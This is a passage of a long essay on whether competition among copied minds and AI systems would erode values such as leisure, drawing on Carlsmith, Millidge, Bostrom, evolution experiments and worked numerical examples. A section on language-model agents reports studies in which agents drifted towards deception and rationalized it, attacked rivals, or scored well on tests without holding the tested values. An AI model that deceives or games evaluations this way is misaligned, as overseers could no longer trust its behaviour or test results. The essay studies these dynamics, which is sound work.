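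Neither scenario requires a large advantage. Suppose that 1 per cent of a population of ems care only about work and the rest love the theatre. In each round of copying, the workers leave 1 per cent more copies per head. The ratio of workers to theatre-lovers starts at 1 to 99 and grows by 1 per cent a round:

workers ÷ theatre-lovers after n rounds = (1 ÷ 99) × 1.01ⁿ

The two groups are equal in size when 1.01ⁿ reaches 99, which takes about 460 rounds, or about nine years at one round a week. Another nine years would bring the workers to 99 per cent of the population. The table shows how long a 1 per cent minority takes to reach half the population with larger and smaller advantages, and how long the same change would take at the pace of human generations.

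| Advantage per round | Rounds to reach half | At one round a week | At one round every 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4,600 | 88 years | 115,000 years |
| 1% | 460 | 9 years | 11,500 years |
| 10% | 48 | 11 months | 1,200 years |

The outcome changes little even if the workers start out rare. If a single worker with the same 1 per cent advantage started among a billion theatre-lovers, its descendants would make up half the population after about 40 years of weekly copying.

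These figures depend on the advantage staying constant and every copy inheriting it. The theatre-lovers could survive as a minority if their disadvantage shrank as they became rarer, perhaps because clients would pay extra for the few lawyers who were good company.

A group can also lose share without dying out. If computers limit the population to a million, the theatre-lovers fall from 990,000 to half a million in nine years and to one after about 35. But if the economy and the population grow by 2 per cent a round, there are more than four thousand times as many theatre-lovers as at the start by the time the two groups are equal in size, and their numbers keep rising for as long as growth lasts.

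Bostrom distinguishes these two ways of being outcompeted and worries about both. He doubts that eudaemonic agents could forever stop fitter rivals from taking their property. He thinks a shrinking share would also be a disaster, because the rivals would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported better lives. Strict property rights might protect what the eudaemonic agents already own, but not resources that nobody owns yet.

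He is right that the share matters to someone who wants the universe as a whole to go well. Someone who wants theatre-lovers to be free to go to plays has less reason to care about it, because secure property and enough income would give theatre-lovers that freedom even if they were one mind in a million. A falling share would threaten that freedom only if it left them too weak to defend themselves.

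### Races that nobody wants to run

Competition can make every competitor worse off by its own standards, or it can favour the competitors with worse standards. In *Can Goodness Compete?*, a talk from July 2025, Carlsmith argues that people often confuse these two problems, although they need different remedies. He thinks that even Scott Alexander's classic essay "Meditations on Moloch" does not separate them well enough. Alexander uses Moloch, a god associated with child sacrifice, as a name for situations in which each competitor gives up something it values to keep up with the others, and all of them end up worse off.

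An arms race is the usual example. Each country builds weapons because the other does, though both would rather have smaller arsenals and spend the money on something else.

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) analyses a similar race to settle the stars. Colonists land at a star, build up resources, and launch "seeds" to stars farther out. Nobody can enforce property rights over unclaimed stars, so each star goes to whoever lands first. If a colony launches N seeds and one in A survives the journey, it founds N ÷ A new colonies on average.

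Suppose, to use invented numbers, that some colonies wait until they can build a thousand seeds, of which ten survive, while others leave as soon as they can build a hundred, of which one survives. The second group only replaces itself, but it moves on sooner and reaches the next stars first. As long as N ÷ A is above one, some colony can get ahead by leaving earlier or flying farther without dying out. The frontier therefore speeds up until N ÷ A equals one, when each colony leaves one successor on average and all the surplus has gone into speed. This resembles the market for contract lawyers, where competition leaves an em with little more than her running costs.

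Hanson compares colonization to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. The colonists use whatever supports fast growth and ignore the rest. Colonists who fall behind hurry to catch up instead of staying to build lasting civilizations.

Carlsmith treats this as a standard case of a race that everyone would prefer to slow down. His remedy is an agreement the parties can trust one another to keep. He admits that this is difficult, but he hopes better technology will help people make credible commitments, and he notes that nobody wants the waste itself. Bostrom describes a less obvious failure of the same kind. A million people may all want eudaemonic agents to exist in the distant future, but each knows that one contribution makes almost no difference and spends the money elsewhere. The eudaemonic agents die out, although everyone would have preferred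 that all million pay into a fund for them.

A harder problem is that, in Hanson's model, colonists' values vary or can mutate, so the frontier eventually belongs to descendants who mainly value whatever keeps them there. The first colonists might gladly sign a treaty against burning the stars, but later ones might not regret burning them, so the treaty has to come early. Hanson (2008) makes the related point that the mix of personalities on the frontier depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

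It is uncertain how far this selection would go. *Space races* models colonists who travel much longer distances between stops, so selection has few generations in which to work. Over twenty generations, a 1 per cent minority with a 1 per cent advantage would grow only to about 1.2 per cent. This is a good reason to doubt that interstellar settlement would transform values quickly, but it doesn't apply to ems on a single planet, who might copy themselves every week.

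### Copying a rival's methods

A general argument suggests that agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage in competition, because they can use any method their rivals use. The AI researcher Paul Christiano called this the strategy-stealing assumption, after game theory proofs that a second player cannot have a winning strategy if the first player could simply adopt it. He offered it only as a crude approximation.

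Carlsmith illustrates this with a utilitarian competing against a machine that wants only to make paperclips. Both gather resources, fight and make deals in the same way until the end, when one uses its winnings for happy lives and the other for paperclips. How much each ends up with depends on its starting position, not on what it wants. Likewise, the theatre-lover can work as long as the worker does and put off seeing plays.

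The assumption looks quite plausible in the race to settle space. A probe has to carry plans for factories and more probes anyway, so an extra instruction to build theatres once the race is over would barely slow it. If it slowed the probe by one part in a billion, the probe would fall ten light years behind over a journey of ten billion light years. The universe's expansion also puts most galaxies permanently out of reach, so the race cannot last forever and small handicaps have limited time to add up.

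People don't have to do the work themselves for their values to compete. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, Carlsmith notes, the guard provides the labour and the parents provide the values. He expects human workers to become hopelessly uncompetitive with AI, but human values could still compete if capable AI systems worked to promote them. This assumes that engineers can make such systems pursue the goals their owners choose, a serious problem that he deliberately sets aside. For ems, it suggests that a clan with a taste for opera could stay competitive by employing workers who don't share it.

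### A rival who likes the race

Someone with locust-like values, in Carlsmith's phrase, wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. If burning an entire galaxy would get a colonist to the next one 1 per cent faster, a paperclip-maker would hate this as much as a theatre-lover would, because it wanted to turn the galaxy into paperclips. The locust wouldn't mind, because it wants to burn resources anyway.

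A theatre-lover can bargain with a paperclip-maker but not with a locust, which values the race itself. Suppose two rivals are competing for ten galaxies. If they race, they burn eight and keep one each, and if they sign a treaty, they get five each. The theatre-lover and the paperclip-maker both prefer five galaxies to one, so they have reason to agree. The locust gains nothing by giving up the race. If the theatre-lover races the same way, she destroys what she wanted to keep, and if she refuses, the locust gets ahead. An arms race has the same structure if one side loves building weapons for their own sake.

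How bad this is depends partly on physics. If defending territory in space is much easier than attacking it, the theatre-lovers could keep what they had claimed, and the locusts would waste only the rest. Carlsmith says that people often tell him they are confident defence is easier, and that their confidence surprises him. One reader who commented on his talk put the chance that defenders have the advantage at perhaps 80 per cent, and guessed that letting locusts run free would lose about 20 per cent of the future's expected value. The reader also warned that, even with good defences, someone with few resources might be able to trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would destroy everything it reached.

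It is also unclear whether anything like a locust would arise. Under questioning, Carlsmith admitted that it is slightly unfair to pick the worst opponent out of all possible values, since real competition might never produce it. But selection could favor locust-like values without anyone setting out to create them. Anyone who comes to love growth for its own sake, rather than as a means, may gain a small advantage, and the table shows how little is needed. Selection might still stop short of a locust, because competitiveness may not be a single scale. A shark beats a gorilla in the water and loses to it on land. If each of two types wins in some conditions, perhaps neither will ever take over.

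In *Consciousness and Competition*, an interview for the podcast ForeCast, Carlsmith treats locust-like values as a matter of degree. The label covers anyone who values means such as power or growth for their own sake, strongly enough to weaken the bargaining position of those who don't. Some of them might accept certain trades. Carlsmith regrets the word "locust" because it makes them sound like pests, and he would like agreements to include them wherever possible. A government could instead forbid people to create such minds, but that would require control over copying and editing.

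### Other handicaps

Good values could have other disadvantages. An agent that refuses to lie, cheat or steal may lose to one that is willing to. The most efficient way to run an economy or an army may involve tyranny or exploitation, and a good agent could not adopt those methods without causing the suffering it wants to prevent. Carlsmith warns against taking comfort from the success of liberal societies, because we can learn little about the full range of possible political systems from a century or so of experience.

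Preventing value drift also takes resources. If the theatre-lovers spend 1 per cent of theirs checking that their copies still love the theatre, they may give the workers the same 1 per cent advantage as in the example above, because workers who don't care what their successors value can skip the checks. Groups that stop to ask whether they are making a mistake also lose time to those that don't. In a race to the stars, the most thoughtful colonists might launch after the others because they spent longer discussing where to go.

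A member of Carlsmith's audience objected that such handicaps could fall on either side, since a bad agent may also have scruples or something fragile to protect. Carlsmith agreed that this was possible. But even if only one of many kinds of rival has no scruples, open competition will favour that one, and the scruples of the others will not help agents with good values.

The handicap from moral constraints is probably the most exaggerated, because being trustworthy can be an advantage. Bostrom imagines that advanced minds might be able to prove their commitments, perhaps by letting others scan them, and so join alliances that they could never betray. Even in a general war over resources, eudaemonic agents might then bargain their way into the winning coalition and be safe afterwards. This would reward keeping promises, though it might not reward refusing to exploit outsiders. The burden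 of checking for drift is harder to avoid, because the theatre-lovers have to keep checking as long as competition lasts.

### Working now to live later

Strategy-stealing raises a separate problem for anyone who values freedom, because it can require them to live like their rivals until they are secure. In Carlsmith's interview, the host imagines utopians who want to garden and play cricket but realise that rivals will overrun them if they start now. So they build factories as fast as their rivals do until they have secured some territory.

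The theatre-lover is in the same position. To match the worker, she has to give up her 14 minutes throughout Hanson's em era, which would last a year or two by the calendar but one or two thousand years of her own time. If short-lived copies do most of the work, the copies who give up theatre will not be the ones who eventually see the play. Selection would also continue among her own copies. After centuries of contract law, a copy who had come to love the work would keep going without the promise of theatre, and the clan would have to stop copies like her from taking over.

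Bostrom notes that some eudaemonic agents might survive only by keeping their inclinations "perpetually suppressed". He adds that the threat of competition alone could make communities live like workers, because those that foresee losing ground may cut back on art and leisure long before any rival appears.

The strategy-stealing assumption is therefore a poor argument for openness on grounds of freedom. If it holds, those with good values may control a large share of resources when competition ends, but while competition lasts they can't act on those values without falling behind. If competition never ends, the theatre-lovers keep their values but never get to act on them.

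Owners of capital can compromise between growth and their other values in a way that a lawyer with 2 a month left over cannot. Suppose that a clan's wealth, before spending, grows as fast as the em economy, and that the clan spends 1 per cent of it each month on music, friends and plays. After two years it would have about a fifth less than a rival that spent nothing, which might be a good bargain, but after ten years it would have 70 per cent less. The clan can afford to live by its values if competition is short, or if it doesn't mind becoming a small part of the economy.

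### How bleak would a locust world be?

Carlsmith thinks the picture of locusts turning the universe into grey sludge may be too pessimistic. Anyone who wants to conquer galaxies has to build excellent spaceships, which takes great intelligence and a deep understanding of nature. Actual locusts are poor competitors by comparison, and a cancer that kills its host dies too. An audience member suggested that a clever founder might send a mindless blight to every galaxy. Carlsmith replied that rivals and unexpected problems would probably favour intelligence eventually, although a blight might hold its territory for a while.

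Intelligence might bring other good things. Carlsmith thinks it is an open question whether all minds that can model themselves and the world are conscious. If they are, a world of locusts would contain a great deal of consciousness. He is less hopeful about pleasure, though it may come from getting what one wants. Some people think good design produces beauty, as in a gazelle, but he doesn't find well-designed missiles very beautiful. Cooperation might survive because it is useful, but people who cooperate only for their own advantage have little reason to be kind to the weak. A competitive world might at least stay varied, constantly producing new types as an ecosystem does.

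Carlsmith doubts that intelligence would be enough to make such minds work out what is good and pursue it, even if there are moral truths for them to find. Getting mathematics right usually helps people gain power, but if being wrong about one branch made minds more powerful, strong selection would favour minds with that blind spot. Selection could likewise favour minds that ignored morality, or understood it and were too weak-willed to act on it.

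The argument that consciousness would survive seems the strongest of these, because it doesn't require competition to reward anything good. If it is right, Bostrom's uninhabited society is much less likely. But it does little to rule out the all-work scenario, since a conscious worker may still want nothing but growth. Someone who cares about freedom would have to ask whether that worker could ever do anything else, and a world of conscious minds that pursue only growth would offer few opportunities to do so.

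Carlsmith is optimistic that agreements could prevent many of the races nobody wants, but he thinks the strategy-stealing assumption may well be false in important ways. He thinks a locust-like future might be acceptable, but that it is likely enough to be terrible that nobody should simply let competition run. He concludes that the best futures would require a good deal of constraint on competition, at least from locust-like values, though he finds the power this would involve frightening. He suggests getting a sense of an unconstrained future by asking how one feels about nature today, which some people find appalling and others see as a mixture of good and bad.

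## What has competition kept and removed in past evolution?

Nature's long record of competition among creatures living at subsistence is some evidence of what selection keeps and removes. The AI researcher Beren Millidge finds this record encouraging. In a talk at a workshop in San Diego in December 2025, he responded to Scott Alexander's fear that competition among vast numbers of AI systems would strip away every value except growth. Millidge argued that humans came out of this kind of competition and still love their friends, so a theory in which it destroys all such values must be wrong somewhere.

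### How competition could produce friendship

Millidge starts from drives that people share with other animals. Affection helps animals that will later need one another's help. Curiosity and play lead them to explore. Anger makes them punish cheats, and envy discourages any one member of a group from becoming powerful enough to ignore the rest. Human societies built abstract values such as duty, honour and charity on these drives and taught those values to children, because groups that did so cooperated better. He thinks liberalism spread for the same reason. It let people who disagreed work together, and liberal societies outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

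In Millidge's view, slack (spare resources that let a creature do something other than survive) does not protect good values, because creatures with slack mostly drift at random and most random changes lead to strange results that nobody would value. Hanson later raised a similar worry about cultures that escape competition.

One commenter on LessWrong replied that evolution could have produced a social, tool-using animal in other ways, with instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. Another distinguished caring about a friend for her own sake from cooperating with her for one's own benefit. Someone who cooperates for their own benefit will betray an ally once the benefit ends, so a world full of cooperation might contain no friendship.

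In a reply that appears to be his own, Millidge agreed that competition doesn't always produce goodness. He claimed only that it can, that it did in human evolution, and that the cooperation it favours need not include humans. The reply is easier to defend than the talk, but much less useful for predicting what digital minds will be like.

### Why the commonest type doesn't always win

Millidge's favourite example of diversity is plankton. They drift in fairly uniform water and compete for the same sunlight, yet no single species has replaced the rest. He gives several reasons, including that an organism has limited energy and so can't excel at everything, and that each species creates openings for others.

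He puts most weight on frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's success depends on how common it is. When one type spreads, its rivals and predators gain more by specializing against it, so its advantage shrinks and rarer types with different strategies recover.

The same could happen among the workers and theatre-lovers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the workers' 1 per cent advantage shrinks as they become common:

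workers' advantage = 1% − (1.25% × workers' share of the population)

When workers make up 40 per cent of the population, their advantage is half a per cent. The advantage falls to zero at 80 per cent, and above that the theatre-lovers do better. The population therefore settles at about four workers to one theatre-lover. This could happen if negotiators who had faced one copy of the most common lawyer knew how to beat all the other copies.

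But frequency dependence protects only types that gain something from being rare. The theatre-lovers in the example survive because their difference wins them clients, not because anyone values their evenings at the theatre. Plankton species are diverse, but all of them are good at living as plankton. Similarly, a market might support a hundred kinds of lawyer who negotiate differently and all work twelve hours a day.

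The ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson, who made the plankton puzzle famous in 1961, suggested another possible explanation, that conditions in the water change before any species can finish eliminating its competitors. Assadi similarly argues that technology now changes too quickly for selection to spread the institutional practices best suited to any one stage of it. He warns that this protection from selection would end if technology stopped changing. It would also be weaker among minds that copied themselves every week, because selection would act much faster.

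### When does cooperation pay?

Millidge doesn't expect cooperative values to evolve everywhere. He lists conditions that favour them and asks whether AI systems would meet each one.

| Condition | Why it favours cooperative values | How digital minds might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | A coalition can restrain any one member | One mind may become far more capable than the others |
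| Gains from trade | Both sides profit from dealing | Minds that each want a single thing have less to exchange |
| Repeated dealings, memory and reputation | Cheats lose later business | Better memories may make this condition easier to meet |
| A need to prevent cheating | Groups come to value honesty and loyalty | Minds that can read one another may not need these values |
| Limited computation | Minds rely on general rules such as "do not steal" | A mind might calculate each time whether stealing pays |

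Repeated dealings can make honesty more profitable than cheating. Suppose two lawyers each earn 3 from a deal when both are honest. A lawyer who cheats an honest partner earns 5, but the partner never trusts her again, and she earns only 1 from each later deal. Honesty earns her at least as much on average if the chance of another deal after each one is at least one half, which means an average of two or more deals in total.

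A spur who will end within the hour may never deal with the same client twice, so she has nothing to gain later from being honest. But her clan will deal with that client again, and clients could reasonably distrust the other copies if one is dishonest. Reputation might therefore work better among copies than among people, as long as the clan can control its members.

The condition about computation is the most troubling for anyone who wants values to last. Millidge suggests that many moral rules are shortcuts, which people follow because they can't work out the consequences of each theft or lie. A mind that could work out those consequences might cooperate just as often without having any values in the ordinary sense. The commenter who raised the point about friendship replied that this doesn't take a superintelligence, because ordinary people drop a habit as soon as it stops being useful,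 as children stop asking their parents for lifts when they grow up.

The balance of power matters too. Another commenter asked whether competition had produced goodness only among humans of similar strength, and pointed to what humans have done to other species. Ems earning near-subsistence wages could still be equal to each other, and a million equally poor lawyers could form a coalition, but they would be much weaker than whoever owned the computers.

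Millidge also thinks digital minds might join into "super-minds" by sharing thoughts and merging goals, much as single cells once joined to form animals. A liver cell serves the body and does not reproduce for its own benefit. A cell that starts to do so becomes cancerous, and Millidge expects a super-mind to need defences against members that copy themselves for their own ends. He thinks such a mind might have appealing values, because minds would join only if its goals included something they wanted. But its members would not be free to copy themselves, and perhaps not free to leave.

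### A virus that lost its genes

In much simpler replicators, selection has removed almost everything. Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, asked what would happen to RNA molecules if they only had to multiply as fast as possible. They used RNA from Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria. In nature, the virus needs genes for its protein coat and for part of the enzyme that copies its RNA. The RNA needed none of these genes in a test tube where the experimenters supplied the finished enzyme.

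Researchers let viral RNA multiply in a tube for 20 minutes, moved a small sample into a fresh tube with the same ingredients, and repeated the process through 74 transfers. Along the way they cut the time in each tube to five minutes, which favoured the molecules that finished copying first. After the fourth transfer, less than two hours in, the RNA produced could no longer make a working virus. By the end the molecules had lost 83 per cent of their length. The short RNA grew 2.6 times as fast as the original, and each copy needed only 17 per cent as much material, so new copies appeared about 15 times as fast (2.6 ÷ 0.17).

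According to a later review, *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, the final molecule had lost all three of the virus's genes but kept the sequence that the enzyme recognizes. The review also describes a run in which the researchers added a chemical that partly blocks copying. Within 25 transfers, the RNA had acquired three mutations and become more resistant to it. Selection can therefore add traits that are useful in a particular environment, as well as simplify.

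Bostrom's mindless outsourcers lose their inner lives much as this virus lost its genes, by relying on something outside themselves to do the work. But selection in the test tube favoured only fast copying, whereas an em must also earn enough to pay for each copy by doing work that clients want, so competition would favour skill and reliability as well as low cost. The experiment is better evidence about interests that no client pays for, which an em might lose as the virus lost the gene for a coat it didn't need.

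### Parasites and cheats in Tierra

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), the ecologist Thomas Ray replaced molecules with computer programs. His system, Tierra, was a virtual computer with a memory of about 60,000 instructions. He started it with one program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself. Programs took turns using the processor, and random changes to their code produced new variants. When memory was about 80 per cent full, the system began deleting programs, starting with older ones and those that made many errors.

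In runs that favoured small programs, the smallest self-copying descendant had 22 instructions and needed 146 processor steps to copy itself, compared with 839 for its ancestor. This resembles what happened to the virus, but Ray also found that the programs began to exploit one another. One mutation produced a 45-instruction program that lacked the copying routine and used a neighbour's. This parasite had an advantage while hosts were common, but when they became scarce it couldn't reproduce and died off, and the hosts recovered. This is a very simple form of frequency-dependent selection.

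Some hosts became immune, and a parasite of 51 instructions got around their immunity. Other programs, which Ray called hyper-parasites, captured a parasite's processor and made it copy their own code. The hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct and left a population of close relatives. Then programs appeared that could copy themselves only next to similar neighbours. Finally, cheats of 27 instructions settled between these cooperating programs and took over their processors.

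Parasites also preserved variety. Ray turned mutation off and ran twenty sizes of host together for 30 million instructions, and eight sizes remained. When he added a parasite and repeated the run, sixteen remained, including the parasite. With mutation on, one run of 526 million instructions produced 366 sizes, 93 of which reached a population of five or more.

Tierra therefore supports Millidge's claims about diversity and cooperation, but it also shows that diversity and cooperation guarantee little. Ray thought the cooperating programs, which were 24 per cent shorter than the ancestor, succeeded because cooperation let them become smaller. They were also vulnerable to cheats, which later appeared. Tierra also could not test whether valuable traits survive, because its ancestor had no interests that could be lost.

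The outcome depended heavily on how Ray chose to divide processor time among programs. As *Complex Structures* explains, selection strongly favours small programs when each program gets an equal share, because they have less to copy. When larger programs got enough extra time for selection to favour size, one run produced programs more than 23,000 instructions long. How computing power is divided among ems could similarly affect whether competition favours whole minds or stripped-down ones.

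### Selection among language-model agents

Some recent experiments use agents built on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which can make plans and discuss them. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Vallinder and Hughes had such agents play a repeated game of giving. After each of ten generations, the more successful half survived and advised the newcomers on strategy. Under similar competition, the results depended on the model. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decreased among those built on GPT-4o, and did not reliably increase among those built on Gemini 1.5.

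The study could not rule out that newcomers tended to write kinder or harsher strategies regardless of selection. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* therefore adds a comparison group without selection and doesn't tell its agents the rules of the market, so that they can't plan around them.

*Evolving Deception* (2026) found a less encouraging result when it tested six language-model agents in 50 scenarios. The agents revised their own behaviour while competing, and they drifted towards deception even where honest strategies remained viable, developing ways to rationalize it. The form of competition also matters. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), attacks made up 9 to 14 per cent of agents' actions when failure meant death, even under moderate pressure. The attacks disappeared when every agent survived but only some could reproduce.

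These agents learned their habits from human writing before the experiments began, so they are a reasonable stand-in for the first ems, whose minds would also be human in origin. But ten generations are weak evidence of what would happen over hundreds of rounds of copying, and an agent's strategy can change without its ultimate goals changing.

### The spread of farming

Competition has changed how nearly everyone lived at least once in human history. Assadi argues that farming replaced foraging because it fed more people from the same land. When growing populations fought over territory, farmers usually won, and over thousands of years foragers had to move, die or start farming. Nobody decided on this outcome for humanity, and Assadi doubts that most people would have chosen it, because early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers.

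The evidence for early farmers' poor health comes from skeletons. Jared Diamond, whose 1987 essay called farming the worst mistake in human history, cited remains from Greece and Turkey suggesting that men's average height fell from about 5 feet 9 inches near the end of the last ice age to 5 feet 3 inches by 3000 BC. At Dickson Mounds in Illinois, people who had taken up maize farming had about four times as much bone damage from anaemia and three times as many lesions from infection as the foragers before them. Assadi adds that farming wasn't really a mistake, since nobody chose it.

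Critics dispute how much the bones show about health. In 1992 James Wood and colleagues pointed out that a disease must last some time before it marks bone, so someone with lesions may have survived an illness that quickly killed a neighbour whose skeleton looks healthy. Cemeteries of growing populations also contain more children because more children were born, so a lower average age at death doesn't prove that individuals faced a greater risk of dying. These objections weaken the case that health got worse, though they don't easily explain why people became shorter.

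We can learn even less about freedom from bones. Worn spines can be a sign of harder work, but they can't show us whether people were free to refuse it. James C. Scott's *Against the Grain* (2017) argues that stored grain was easy to tax and helped early states control their subjects, but also that those states appeared thousands of years after farming began. David Graeber and David Wengrow's *The Dawn of Everything* (2021) argues that many communities farmed part-time for long periods, and that some gave up farming. If these books are right, competition eventually determined how most people got their food, but not how they were governed. This supports Assadi's claim that competition can produce a world nobody chose, but it is much weaker evidence that competition destroys freedom.

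Farmers also kept music, religion and friendship, which is some support for openness. But ten thousand years is only about 400 human generations, so selection may have had too little time to remove them. Ems who copied themselves weekly would go through as many generations in less than eight years. For a long time, foragers who disliked farming could also move to land that farmers didn't want. Ems who dislike the market couldn't leave it as easily, because they would have to run on a computer that someone owns.

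### Dogs, cats and contract lawyers

The biologist Richard Lewontin held that natural selection needs only variation, inheritance, and differences in reproduction that depend on the inherited traits, so it can happen without a fight for survival. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued that AI systems already meet these conditions, and that competition between companies and armies would therefore make the systems selfish and deceptive. The philosopher Maarten Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, replied that dogs meet the conditions too, but breeders decided which dogs reproduced and mostly chose friendly ones.

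Boudry called an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. He considered AI systems domesticated because people decided which ones to develop and release. He also argued that buyers want safe products. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety. He agreed with Hendrycks that superintelligent AI systems could become dangerous if people let them compete in a truly Darwinian environment, where the most ruthless survive and reproduce.

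The argument shows that selection need not favour selfishness, but breeding works only as well as the breeder's judgment, and dogs still sometimes bite after thousands of years of it. Darwin, in a passage that Boudry quotes, says that people can select only for traits they can see. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) models a similar problem for AI systems. In its model, systems that score well on tests attract more users and so have more descendants. If a system can score well without having the values the test is meant to detect, selection will favour it anyway.

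For ems, the answer depends on who controls copying. An em lawyer who decides for herself when to make a copy is not domesticated by Boudry's standard, although clients influence which lawyers can afford to. Clients will choose her for her price and her contracts, and may never learn how she treats her friends. If an owner decides when to copy her, she is domesticated, and selection may well make her gentle. But Darwin also wrote that "Man selects only for his own good", and an owner who selected that way would produce the docile workers that Caplan described. Boudry recalls a cow in Douglas Adams's fiction that breeders have designed to want to be eaten. The cow is perfectly unselfish, but breeding it to be that way does not advance freedom.

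### Minds that plan, edit themselves and copy exactly

Qβ's RNA lost its genes through copying errors, which digital minds could avoid. But exact copying would not keep a population varied. In Ray's run without mutation, twelve of the twenty sizes still disappeared, because selection can act on differences that already exist. Ems copied from a thousand different people would have many such differences.

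Editing would add new differences, and they would not be random. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes Darwinian evolution, which selects among existing variants, from Lamarckian evolution, in which later models inherit what earlier ones learned. In a third kind, the agent itself decides where to search for improvements. The RNA and Tierra experiments tested only Darwinian evolution. Farming also spread partly by Lamarckian evolution, because foragers could learn it and teach it to their children. *Evolving Deception* is closer to the third kind. None of these cases involved a mind that could look for changes that would earn more money while deliberately protecting its other values. Such a mind might lose those values much faster than the RNA lost its genes, or not at all.

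The comparison with nature is even weaker for agents that can plan. *The Future of Darwinism* (Tomasik, 2013) discusses Paul Christiano's argument that selection has favoured selfishness because most creatures act for the short term. Those that want to help others do so immediately, while those that want power accumulate it. An altruist who plans can gather resources first and help later, which is the reasoning behind the strategy-stealing assumption. Christiano adds that selection favours patience, since patient investors end up with more money and people who care about the distant future may have more children to influence it.

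Tomasik finds this plausible enough to expect some altruism to survive, but only as a minority value. Companies and governments also plan ahead, and an egoist who expected to live for a billion years would be as patient as any altruist. He expects powerful agents to keep helping one another because they benefit from it, but he is unsure whether compassion for the powerless will last. Past evolution therefore gives us more reason to expect rival clans to treat each other well than to expect a clan to treat a spur with an hour to live well.

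## What would it take to stop the drift, and what freedom would that cost?

Anyone who wants the love of theatre to last can't rely on selection to preserve it and would have to interfere. Bostrom argues that if competition does work against eudaemonic agents, a civilization can save them only by either preventing the types that would replace them from appearing or changing the conditions of success so that eudaemonic agents do as well as their rivals.

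### Exact copies that still change

Preventing new types looks easy for software, because repeated checks could catch nearly every copying error. Engineers could also encrypt the designs of self-copying machines, so that a random change would almost certainly destroy a machine instead of altering it.

Even a perfect copy of a mind can change after it is made. A copied contract lawyer may come to care only about work, though nothing in the original suggested it, or she may meet an idea that changes her. If she buys a better memory, it may alter her character in ways nobody predicted. If minds share modules, two harmless modules may behave unexpectedly when combined. Bostrom says that to prevent all this, a society might have to ban individual experiments and enhancement and permit no social reorganization. He calls the result a "fossilized world" and thinks it undesirable in itself.

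Even this ban would fail if the founders included people who would upload, make many copies of themselves and gladly give up leisure if that helped them multiply, as some people alive today would. Even one of them could be enough, like the single worker among a billion theatre-lovers. Such people would "somehow have to disappear", and Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to arrange that. He would use prevention only against clear and specific dangers, for example by outlawing powerful AI systems with goals hostile to human values.

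### Taxing the workers

Bostrom therefore considers changing the conditions that determine which types thrive. Laws already affect those conditions, so a government could adjust them deliberately. He suggests taxing outsourcing and subsidizing whole minds, at rates that keep whole minds competitive. People would then outsource only the tasks where they gain most from it. A ban on outsourcing would be cruder, because hired modules would do many jobs best.

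He gives no figures, but a simple case shows how large the tax might be. Suppose a worker earns 101 and a theatre-lover earns 100, and each type copies itself in proportion to its income after tax. The two types will grow equally fast if the government removes the gap of 1. With equal numbers of each, it can do this by taking 0.5 from every worker and giving 0.5 to every theatre-lover. More generally:

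tax on each worker = income gap × theatre-lovers' share of the population

If theatre-lovers are a fifth of the population, each worker pays only 0.2. If workers earn 150 because they outsource so much, and there are as many workers as theatre-lovers, each worker pays 25, or a sixth of their income. Many governments already collect more than that. The hard part is keeping the tax in force everywhere and forever, because the workers start to gain again as soon as anyone stops collecting it.

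Officials would also have to decide who counts as a theatre-lover. They could select only for traits they can see, such as attendance, so they might end up paying millions of lawyers to sit through plays that bore them. The subsidy also wouldn't make theatre-lovers rich if they could still copy themselves freely, because they would do so until each was near subsistence again. Their time for plays would depend on the subsidy, and so on officials continuing to approve of how they spent it.

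Bostrom would act only against types of mind that would shrink the room available to eudaemonic agents, rather than tax every other type out of existence. People benefit from other species that don't threaten them, and eudaemonic agents might benefit from unconscious robots in the same way. Robots that owned property could reduce the eudaemonic agents' share of the world's wealth while increasing the total amount those agents own.

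### Why the market wouldn't do this unaided

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that theatre-lovers could remain theatre-lovers just by spending their own money, without a subsidy. An economist might ask why they need a subsidy to do what they enjoy, since governments don't usually tax investment to encourage people to spend more on themselves.

Property is never perfectly safe. Either side could rob the other, but he expects the less productive side to lose more on balance. Property rights also don't cover stars that nobody owns yet.

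Another is that theatre-lovers may stop loving the theatre. Suppose one in a thousand turns into a worker in each weekly round of copying and no worker ever turns back. Half the theatre-lovers would be gone in about 13 years, even if workers had no other advantage. To offset this, just as many workers would have to become theatre-lovers, and a market gives them no reason to. Bostrom suggests that minds could protect themselves with "safety pacts". Before changing herself, a lawyer would give someone she trusted, perhaps a copy of herself, the power to undo the change if she became someone she would not have approved of.

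His remaining reason is the free-rider problem, in which everyone wants a fund for eudaemonic agents but nobody pays for it. A tax solves this by making everyone contribute.

### Why one country couldn't do it alone

If a single country adopted the tax and it worked, the country would be spending resources on something other than growth, so its rivals would outgrow it. Selection would then act between countries instead of between minds. If the rivals' economies doubled every month and the country's growth was 5 per cent slower, the rivals would grow eightfold relative to it over five years. The country would then have to abandon the policy or become too weak to defend it. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, since it has no rivals to fall behind.

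He adds that a war over resources might produce a singleton anyway. If the winners had permanently bound themselves to their alliance, they would in effect be a global regime that enforced its own laws. He would prefer to get there by agreement rather than by war.

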